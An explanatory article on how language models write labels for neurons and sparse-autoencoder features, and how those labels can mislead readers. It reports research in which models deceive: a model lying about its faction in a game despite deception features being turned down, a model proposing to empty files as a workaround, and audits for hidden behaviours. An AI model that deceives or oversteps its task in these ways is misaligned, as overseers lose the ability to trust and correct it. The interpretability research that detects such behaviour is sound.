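# How automatically written labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features anchor the people who read them

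## What feature labels are and where people read them

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what makes one internal part of a language model activate. Language models now write almost all of these labels. Researchers read them to find out what a model was representing, such as a city, a bug in some code, or a lie, while it produced a piece of text. Someone who inspects a model finds unnamed lists of numbers, so the label is often the first thing they see in plain English.

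### Neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. A neuron is a computing unit in a layer. For each token, it outputs a number called its activation, and it fires when that number is above zero. A natural way to interpret a model is to look up which tokens make each neuron fire and write down what they have in common.

The inputs that make a neuron fire often have nothing obvious in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer and 512 neurons. One neuron fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it fires on two or more unrelated kinds of input. When such a neuron fires in a transcript, a reader can't tell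 from the firing alone which kind of input caused it, and a label that mentions only citations will be wrong much of the time. One member of the team scored the network's neurons for interpretability without knowing what he was scoring, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that he could not form a guess about it.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in a plain-language account that each concept therefore involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right, researchers should look for and label these combinations rather than individual neurons.

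### Sparse autoencoders and features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that looks for those combinations. It takes the model's activations for one token at one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The encoder works out how active each feature is:

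$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $D$ numbers that the model holds for the token, $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for feature $i$, and $b_i^{\text{enc}}$ is a learned constant. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the original numbers from the active features:

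$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}$$

In this equation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. If only features 7 and 12 are active on a token, at 4 and 1.5, the reconstruction is the offset plus 4 times direction 7 plus 1.5 times direction 12. Real sums have more terms, but still use a small fraction of the dictionary. In all three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, an average token had fewer than 300 active features out of a million or more.

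Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{dec}}\|_2$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term grows with the total activation, which pushes most features to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

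Nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training checks whether a person could say what a feature stands for, and each feature comes out as an index number. In the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the feature for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge is number 31,164,353, and somebody had to look at the text it fires on to find that out. Reconstruction also loses information. The autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% may lie outside every feature, where no label can describe it.

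Features are still far easier to describe than neurons. In blind scoring by Bricken and colleagues, features had a median score of 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. But an SAE does not guarantee one concept per feature. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. This is a problem for anyone who reads a transcript by starting with the most active features.

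### Dictionaries too large to label by hand

The blind scoring covered 162 features and neurons. Bricken and colleagues called the work labor intensive and apologised for the small sample. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features, and about eight months later the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million. Roughly 65% of those never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million to describe. Even at one minute each, describing them would take one person 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work.

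Smaller dictionaries would take less work to label, but they merge some concepts and miss others. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their million-feature dictionary, where the 34-million-feature dictionary had eleven more specific ones. Even the larger dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. The team estimates that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to have one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

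Researchers use language models to label features. A model sees text on which a feature fires and writes a description. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) chose this method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* because it scales to thousands of features. GPT-4's labels for the first five features in one of their dictionaries included "legal terms and court case references", which is a usable description, and "actions performed by a subject or object", which is broad enough to fit much of English text.

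### The feature dashboard

People usually see a label on a feature dashboard, a web page that collects the evidence about one feature. The best-known public source is the website Neuronpedia. One example is its page for feature 5078, from a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

*SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its feature pages, shows the label first, at the top left. GPT-4o-mini wrote the label for feature 5078, "references to panels or discussions in written content". A language model also scores some labels out of 100, and visitors can vote on a label or add their own.

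A configuration panel lists the model, the layer, the dictionary and the text used to produce the page. For this feature, Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The page reports an activation density (the share of tokens on which the feature fires) of 0.037%, which is roughly 1,700 tokens. On a full dashboard, a histogram shows how strongly the feature fired on those tokens.

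Two columns list output tokens. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The "positive logits" column lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises most, and the "negative logits" column lists those it lowers most. For feature 5078, all ten promoted tokens are spellings of "panel" or "panels". The suppressed tokens are unrelated to one another and include scraps of code, the word ending "ificantly" and the name Fortaleza.

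The top-activating examples come next. These are the passages on which the feature's activation is highest, with each token shaded to show how strongly the feature activates on it. Readers can also type new text into a test box to see whether the feature activates.

Even this harmless label leaves a fair amount of uncertainty about what the feature fires on. The ten promoted tokens would look the same if it fired on solar panels or comic-strip panels, and none of them is a word for a discussion. To find out, a reader has to go through the examples or type "solar panel" into the box. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), who built a visual tool on Neuronpedia's data, say that labels need this kind of checking against actual activations, and that going through hundreds of examples by hand is slow and often leaves people with an incomplete picture.

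Some pages give readers less evidence to check the label against. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled one feature in a newer dictionary of about 262,000 features. The tokens Neuronpedia lists as promoted by this feature include "VIDED", "Resolved", "tidy" and a Korean word, all with nearly the same weak score, and its density rounds to 0.000%. Without the label, a reader would probably learn little about the feature from these details.

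The label is a conclusion displayed above the evidence for it, and some readers see it before they reach the feature's page. Neuronpedia lets readers search 50 million features and other internal directions, and ranks the results by how closely their labels match the query. An online explainer of SAEs by Google PAIR, a research group at Google, labels each feature and shows the examples when the reader hovers over it. The worry is what psychologists would call anchoring, in which a first piece of information pulls later judgement towards it.

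AI agents can also read feature labels. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in models, gives an agent a tool that returns features from the model under investigation, with ready-made labels. The tool starts from the 50 most active features at each token position. Before the agent sees the results, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discards features marked as low-level or syntactic, along with any position whose features do not form a coherent cluster.

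### From a firing to a conclusion

*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes how an automated pipeline searched training transcripts for unusually strong feature activations. In one transcript, the model proposed emptying some files as a workaround instead of deleting them. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired on words such as "dishonest".

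It is very tempting to conclude that the model was representing guilt about what it was doing. Perhaps it was. But "dishonest" was right there in the text, and a feature for the vocabulary of moral disapproval would fire on that word too, whoever the disapproval was aimed at. The tempting conclusion needs three separate claims to hold, and the label by itself establishes none of them:

1. The label fits the feature. Across many texts, the feature fires on guilt and shame over wrongdoing, and not on a lot of other things.
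2. The label fits this firing. Guilt or shame over wrongdoing is what set the feature off on this word in this transcript.
3. The feature affected the output. Without it, the model would have written something different.

The first few examples of a feature firing may not include the inputs needed to tell whether its label fits. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". "Typos" would have been a reasonable label, but the feature did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it did fire on code that divided by zero and contained no typo. They concluded that it represented errors in code. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its description, partly because it is hard to produce such text without bias.

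A label can fit a feature well overall and still be wrong about a particular firing. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which can be identified by simple character ranges. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, but the share was 98% when the activation was above 5 and only 25% when the feature was barely active. The label's accuracy therefore depends heavily on activation strength, which a bare list of labels doesn't show.

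A feature can be highly active and have very little effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They turned features off one at a time to measure how much each one made "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effects. But the sadness feature was not among the three with the highest average activation, which were, in order, the features for wanting to be alone, for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and for the word "alone".

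Researchers can also test whether a feature affects the model's output by steering, which means changing the feature's activation while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, and researchers could not have obtained it just by looking at where the feature fires.

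Even if the guilt feature passed all of these tests, that would not by itself show that the model felt guilty or knew it was doing wrong. Templeton and colleagues likewise say of their own deception features that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

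## How a language model writes a label

Researchers produce most automatic labels in the same few steps. They run a large corpus of text through a model and record the activations of each unit (a neuron or feature). For each unit, they select some passages on which it fires, mark the tokens it fires on, and ask a second language model, called the explainer model, what the passages have in common. They store its answer, a short phrase, as the label. The explainer works only from its prompt, so the label can include something the earlier steps left out only if the explainer guesses it correctly.

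In the newer *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. But they say that the field still relies primarily on observed behaviour. *NeuronScope* (2026), which divides the work among several AI agents, still starts from passages with high activations.

### Origins in vision and in GPT-2

The approach has a forerunner in computer vision. Earlier methods gave each neuron in an image model a label from a fixed list of concepts, which was no help with a neuron that fired on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions instead. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, masks everything except the regions with the strongest activations,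 and searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is the set of image regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the neuron. The second term penalises stock phrases that would fit almost anything, and $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty. To estimate the probabilities, the team collected 60,000 descriptions from people, three for each of about 20,000 units. MILAN still made mistakes that later systems also make. For example, its description of a neuron that fired on dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

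In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of the kind they studied in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, found the five excerpts with the highest activation for each neuron, and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one.

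A widely used current version is Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* to label SAE features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. They typically showed the model 40 passages of 32 tokens each.

### An invented feature

The example below follows one invented feature through every step to show what each step loses. The feature fires on a number that replaces or contradicts a number given earlier in the text. The tokens it fires on are in bold.

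| Passage | Activation | Earlier in the same text |
|---|---|---|
| dispense **50** mg once a day with breakfast | 8.6 | an order for 500 mg |
| run the infusion at **20** mg per hour overnight | 8.3 | a rate of 200 mg per hour |
| her chart now lists **75** mg of aspirin | 8.1 | a chart entry of 300 mg |
| the last train leaves at **10:40** from platform 2 | 2.4 | a departure time of 11:15 |
| police put the crowd at **4,000** | 1.9 | an organiser's estimate of 7,000 |
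| take 200 mg of ibuprofen with water | 0 | no other figure |

The explainer will not see the right-hand column, for reasons that come up below.

### The corpus

Which features get a label depends on the corpus. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the package page for Delphi, recommends at least 10 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues used that many, in stretches of 256 tokens, to label a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired, so the explainer had no examples of them to work from, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, only 5% never fired. With 256-token stretches from a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired.

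This complicates the goal of enumerative safety, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a complete, understandable list of a model's features that would guarantee the model has no dangerous behaviour such as deception. The list is most likely to miss features that fire only in rare situations, and some of the situations people worry about are rare.

For features that do fire, the choice between the two corpora made little difference. Paulo and colleagues had another language model use the labels to pick out which passages made a feature fire. Median accuracy was 0.74 for labels from one corpus and 0.76 for labels from the other, against about 0.5 for guessing. But both corpora were broad mixtures of text, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a language or genre is missing from the corpus. Suppose the corpus for the invented feature has hospital records and news reports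 but no chat logs. The feature would also fire when a user tells a chatbot that the budget is $300, not $3,000, but the recorded activations wouldn't show it.

### Selecting the passages

Bills and colleagues recorded activations on 3.84 million tokens and gave GPT-4 at most 320 of those tokens per neuron. With so few tokens, it makes sense to pick the top-activating examples, which tend to be clear and similar to one another. For the invented feature, they are all prescriptions, so "medication dosages" would be a sensible label for the explainer to write.

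Suppose the feature fires on 1,000 passages in the corpus. A hundred are corrected dosages, with activations of about 8, and the other 900 are corrected times, prices and crowd sizes, with activations of about 2. "Medication dosages" then covers one firing in ten. Other ways of choosing 40 passages would give the explainer a different mix:

| Selection scheme | Dosages among the 40 passages | Likely label |
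|---|---|---|
| Highest activations only | 40 | medication dosages |
| Random, or equal numbers from ten activation levels | about 4 | numbers and quantities |
| Random, weighted by activation | about 12 | specific quantities, often medication doses |

In the weighted scheme, a passage with an activation of 8 is four times as likely to be chosen as one with an activation of 2. Dosages account for 800 of the 2,600 units of total activation (31%), so they make up about 12 of the 40 passages. EleutherAI has tried mixing 20 passages from the top 200 with 20 from the whole range, which would have much the same effect here.

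None of the three labels is right. The first is too narrow. The second covers every firing, but it also fits a great many numbers on which the feature doesn't fire. The third is a compromise between the two, but a reader still wouldn't guess from it that the feature is related to corrections.

Paulo and colleagues found both kinds of error in real features. The explainer used the top examples of one feature to write a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from across the whole range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and accuracy at picking out passages where the feature fires rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The top examples produced a label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. The wider sample produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles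 and words for possession or quantity, and accuracy fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Over about 500 features, wide sampling did slightly better than top examples on two of three tests. Median accuracy was 0.74 with either random or level-by-level sampling, against 0.72 with top examples only. When the model had to judge whether the right tokens were marked, the figures were 0.76 and 0.77 against 0.73. Top examples did best on the third test, which scored how similar the label was in meaning to each passage. The test passages also came evenly from ten activation levels, which favours labels written from a similar spread, as EleutherAI acknowledges about its own experiments. I think this is modest evidence for wide sampling, and much stronger evidence that the right scheme varies from feature to feature.

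Showing more passages helps only up to a point. The median accuracy was 0.71 with 10 passages, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60.

### Cutting and marking them

Delphi cuts each passage to a short window. Paulo and colleagues say 32 tokens are enough for most features, and modest changes to the length hardly affected their scores. They expect to miss features that depend on longer text but leave those for future work, since longer windows would mean fewer passages or a more expensive explainer.

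The invented feature is one of those that depend on text outside the window. The order for 500 mg came a paragraph before the 50 mg, so the window contains the correction but not the order it corrected. Choosing different passages can't fix the label at this point, because even all 1,000 would give the explainer no evidence that an earlier number mattered.

The marks on the active tokens also lead the explainer to describe the marked text rather than what caused the activation. Bills and colleagues put each token on its own line with its activation, including the zeros. Delphi keeps the passage readable, puts double angle brackets around the active tokens, and lists their activations afterwards. In both formats, when "50" is marked in front of "mg", the explainer describes a dose.

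Lee and colleagues compared the original layout with four simpler ones. The original took 2,338 tokens per prompt, and the simpler ones took between 886 and 1,360. Five members of the team rated the labels without knowing which layout had produced each one. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the original layout averaged 3.5 out of 5 and the best alternative 4.3. With GPT-4 the averages were almost identical, at about 4.4. For one neuron, the five layouts produced five labels about retail that differed little except in wording. A stronger explainer can apparently handle a clumsy layout, and changing the layout doesn't give it any new passages. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* labelling option still uses the original layout, with newer GPT models.

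### Passages on which the feature is silent

In both standard procedures, the explainer receives only passages that make the unit fire. The zeros in the older layout mark only individual tokens within those passages on which the unit did not fire. The explainer therefore never receives the ibuprofen instruction in the table, which would immediately count against the label "medication dosages".

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer that is never shown "stop" in other settings could easily write a label that is too broad, saying that the feature fires on the word "stop". If all its examples contain "don't", its label could be too narrow and leave out "won't". A single label can have both faults. "Medication dosages" is too narrow because it leaves out the train times, and too broad because it includes doses that nobody has corrected.

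Bills and colleagues noticed early that the labels were overly broad, and their contribution notes credit Leo Gao with spotting this first. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, later found that the neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence about grocery shopping. One remedy is to look for such cases deliberately. OpenAI reported higher scores when GPT-4 first proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its label using the neuron's activations on them.

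### One short phrase

The explainer must then summarize the patterns it has found in a phrase. Delphi's standard prompt calls for a short, concise answer, lets the explainer leave uninformative examples unmentioned, and includes the instruction "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." These instructions are reasonable if the aim is a label that people can scan quickly, but they also direct the explainer to leave out minority patterns and doubts. For example, if a feature fires on two unrelated things and one appears in only three of the 40 passages, those three will look uninformative.

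The prompt also contains worked examples. One has three passages with the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This may be a good guess, but the only evidence for the part about positive sentiment is that the three passages are cheerful, because the example includes no gloomy idiom that fails to activate the unit.

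Neuronpedia has at least seven candidate labels for one feature, including "famous titles, first word", "famous book and movie titles" and "title fragments and their continuation". Each would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on different text. Some Neuronpedia pages also store the explainer's reasoning, which shows how much information can be lost when it writes a label. For another feature, the explainer described the top passages as diverse (they include medical research, a question about a zip archive and a person's name) but still proposed a "common thread" of short introductory tokens and whatever usually follows them. The explainer's task is to find something that the passages share, and with enough abstraction it nearly always can. One GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia is labelled "detailed and extensive information or analysis on a wide range of topics", which is the sort of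 phrase that MILAN's second term penalises.

Compressing the evidence into a label does little harm when the evidence is consistent. In another stored example on Neuronpedia, the explainer received passages mentioning Welsh, Breton and Irish, strongly activating fragments of Welsh and Gaelic words, and a list of promoted output tokens that included "Gael" and "Ireland". A label about Celtic languages fits that evidence well.

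Promoted output tokens can also help when the passages don't. EleutherAI describes a feature whose active tokens looked like an arbitrary mix of function words and punctuation until the explainer received the promoted tokens, which were "her", "she" and their variants. On average, though, EleutherAI found that this kind of extra information did not significantly improve the labels, and that the explainer often focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer labels.

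For the invented feature, the explainer might reason that all the passages give drug doses and that one contains the word "now", so the feature could relate to prescription changes. This guess is the closest the process gets to the truth. But it rests on one word in one passage, and the prompt forbids listing alternatives, so the stored label is "medication dosages".

### What a label costs

Writing labels has become very cheap. The figures below cover only the explainer's work, not scoring. Lee and colleagues spent $200 per 1,000 neurons with GPT-4 and $2.50 with GPT-3.5, but they wrote five labels per neuron, so the table divides their figures by five.

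| Explainer model | Cost per label | Cost per million labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 cents | $40,000 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 cents | $500 | Lee and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 cents | $3,400 | EleutherAI |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 cents | $200 | Paulo and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.016 cents | $160 | EleutherAI |

Labelling the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $2,400 at Llama's price, while labelling them by hand would take a century of work.

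A stronger explainer model doesn't necessarily write better labels. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found almost no difference between labels from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person who labelled 100 features by hand. Their median accuracies at picking out passages where a feature fires were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.74, respectively. That person would probably also have labelled the invented feature "medication dosages".

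## How well labels predict when a feature fires

The label "medication dosages" predicts that the feature will fire on dosages and nothing else. The invented feature violates this prediction both by firing on a corrected train time, which is called off-label firing, and by not firing on the ibuprofen instruction, which is called a silent case. Researchers count these errors separately because rewording a label to remove one kind often produces more of the other.

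### Precision, recall and the pet neuron

Take a set of test inputs. Let $C$ be the inputs that fit the label and $A$ the inputs on which the unit fires. Vertical bars give the number of inputs in a set, so $|A \cap C|$ is the number that fit the label and also make the unit fire. Then:

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} \qquad\qquad \text{label recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}$$

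Label precision is the share of fitting inputs that make the unit fire, so every silent case lowers it. Label recall is the share of the unit's firings that fit the label, so off-label firing lowers it. Two common measures combine them into a single number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

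F1 averages precision and recall, giving more weight to the lower of the two. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and make the unit fire, divided by the number that do at least one.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the measures with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pet neuron" fires on the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels for it would score as follows (the F1 values follow from the formula above):

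| Label | Label precision | Label recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The label "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog, but it misses one of the neuron's three firings, which is on a cat. "Animal" covers all three firings, so its recall is perfect, but the neuron does not fire on half the animals.

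Checking a label against the top-activating examples on a dashboard tests only recall, and only for strong activations. If a neuron fires on pets, every top example would show an animal, so the label "animal" would pass despite being too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that studies have the same problem when they ask crowdworkers whether a label fits a neuron's most activating images. F1 and IoU both penalise "animal", and they were among the five of 18 measures that passed the team's sanity tests.

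For the invented feature, 100 of 1,000 firings are on dosages, so "medication dosages" has a label recall of 10%. If the corpus contains 2,000 dosages, the label's precision is 5% and its F1 is about 0.07. "Numbers and quantities" would have a recall of 100%, but if the corpus contains 50,000 numbers, its precision is 2% and its F1 is lower, at about 0.04.

Some papers reverse the terms precision and recall because they score the feature as a detector of a concept, rather than the label as a predictor of when the feature fires. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of SAEs on artificial data, evaluates each feature as a classifier for the known concept it matches best. Its "precision", the share of firings on which the concept is present, corresponds to label recall, and its "recall" corresponds to label precision, so F1 is the same under either convention.

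### Testing the labels for GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error for the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. To give the labels a good chance of success, the team tested 300 drawn at random from the about 1,700 labels (0.6% of the total) that scored 0.8 or more.

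For each label, they built two sets of sentences. The first tests whether the neuron fires when the label fits. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. The second tests whether the neuron also fires when the label doesn't fit. They searched a large corpus for words that made the neuron fire, then asked GPT-3.5 whether each word fit the label. GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling, so for labels about the form of words, a program checked the fit. The team also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

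The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neurons did not fire on over a third of the phrases that fit their labels, and half of their firings in the test were on text that did not fit. The labels still contained information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00. Labels about the form of words had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

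The recall figure is a share of the firings in the test sentences, and GPT-3.5 wrote many of those sentences to fit the label. Recall could well be lower in ordinary text, where few words fit any given label.

Some of the errors look arbitrary:

| Label | The neuron fired on | It stayed silent on | It also fired in a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| years, specifically four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | revamping a website |
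| color-related words | violet and pink | magenta | opening a bakery |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | themselves | herself | twisting a doorknob |

Other errors come from a condition that the label leaves out. The neuron labelled "days of the week", which missed "Thursday", seems to depend on whether a word follows "on". It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". Leaving this condition out of the label lowered both its precision and its recall.

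The team also looked through 100 labels whose neurons fired off-label. In at least six cases, the neuron fired on the opposite of what its label described. One neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" had similar activations when the team replaced words like "tiny" with words like "enormous". More often, the neuron fired on inputs that were unrelated to the label but had something in common with each other, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

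Counting a label's errors also requires deciding what the label means. One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If question marks fit this label, its precision is lower when the neuron doesn't fire on them. If they don't fit, its recall is lower when the neuron does fire on them. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly ambiguous. It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella or lasagne.

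F1 rose to 0.73 when Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to the one being tested. But a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the performance came from the training rather than the labels.

### Swapping a neuron's value

A neuron can fire exactly when its label predicts and still have no influence on the model's answer. Huang and colleagues tested for influence by swapping activations between prompts. They first ran the model on a source prompt $s$, such as "The year after 2000 is", and recorded the neuron's activation $z$. They then ran it on a base prompt $b$, such as "The year after 2023 is", with the neuron's activation set to $z$. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001:

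$$\tau\left(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\right) = \tau\left(M(s)\right)$$

Here $M(s)$ is everything the model computes on the source prompt, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is everything it computes on the base prompt with neuron $a$ set to $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the answer. A task's score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the equation holds.

The tasks cover six kinds of concept, which together account for about 27% of all the labels. The team wrote two tasks for each concept, including these:

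| Concept in the label | Share of labels | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert a distance from miles to kilometres |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb into the past tense |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she" to match a name |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Give the day after a stated date |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose "was" or "were" to match a noun |

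They filled each template with at least 30 different words or numbers, checked that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and made 256 random pairs of prompts.

The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so they swapped groups ranging from 1% to 100% of the neurons tested. Groups chosen by their labels did about as well as groups chosen at random, except on numbers, where they did modestly better. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the concept did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the effect.

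Models spread concepts across many neurons, which would explain why swapping single neurons did nothing, but not why groups chosen by label were so poor when groups of the same size chosen by activation were useful. The comparison somewhat favours the activations, because the team measured them on the test prompts themselves.

Similar experiments with SAE features have had mixed results. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it lied about its faction. The experimenters searched for features with labels about deception, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned them down as far as the tool allowed, but the model still lied. The labels may have been inaccurate, or the dictionary may not have contained the mechanism behind the lies.

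*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports success in steering with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that approximate what a layer computes. Out of ten features linked to deception, the researchers steered two together, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Steering the pair downwards scored 100%, against an average of 45.8% for control pairs, and steering it upwards scored 17.3% against 3.7%. But the control pairs came from the other eight deception features, and the researchers chose the effective pair by looking at how the features were connected, which they could not have learned from the labels alone.

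### Features that miss text like their own examples

The GPT-2 XL results are about neurons in an old model. SAE features tend to be easier to describe, so their labels should predict firing better. With features, though, a wrong label is not the only possible reason for a failure to fire on text that matches the label. Even if the label is right, the feature may fire unreliably on the thing it appears to represent.

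In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the second cause by not using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fires, ten of them top-activating examples. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts like them, such as new sentences about watermelons if the passages were all about watermelons. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. This share is the label precision that a perfect label would have.

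When the team also showed GPT the automatic label in early trials, the features fired less often on the new texts, apparently because some labels were too general. This suggests that real labels have lower precision than a reader would infer from the sensitivity figures.

The main results come from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The 82 features have consistent examples but fail to fire on at least half of the new texts that resemble those examples.

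Bad imitations by GPT are unlikely to explain most of the failures. To check, the team had people compare new texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to make a feature fire as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did make the feature fire. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The sample is small, and at least one member of the team did some of the rating.

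The 6% figure is fairly low, and labels for most of the other features did well, but the team had already cut its sample from 10,000 features to 2,061. To be kept, a feature had to fire on at least 15 passages in two million tokens, and to keep firing on at least 90% of its passages after the team cut them to ten tokens on either side of the active one. The invented feature would fail the second test, because the number being corrected is a paragraph away. The results therefore cover fairly common features that respond to nearby words. Labels could do much worse on rarer or more context-dependent features.

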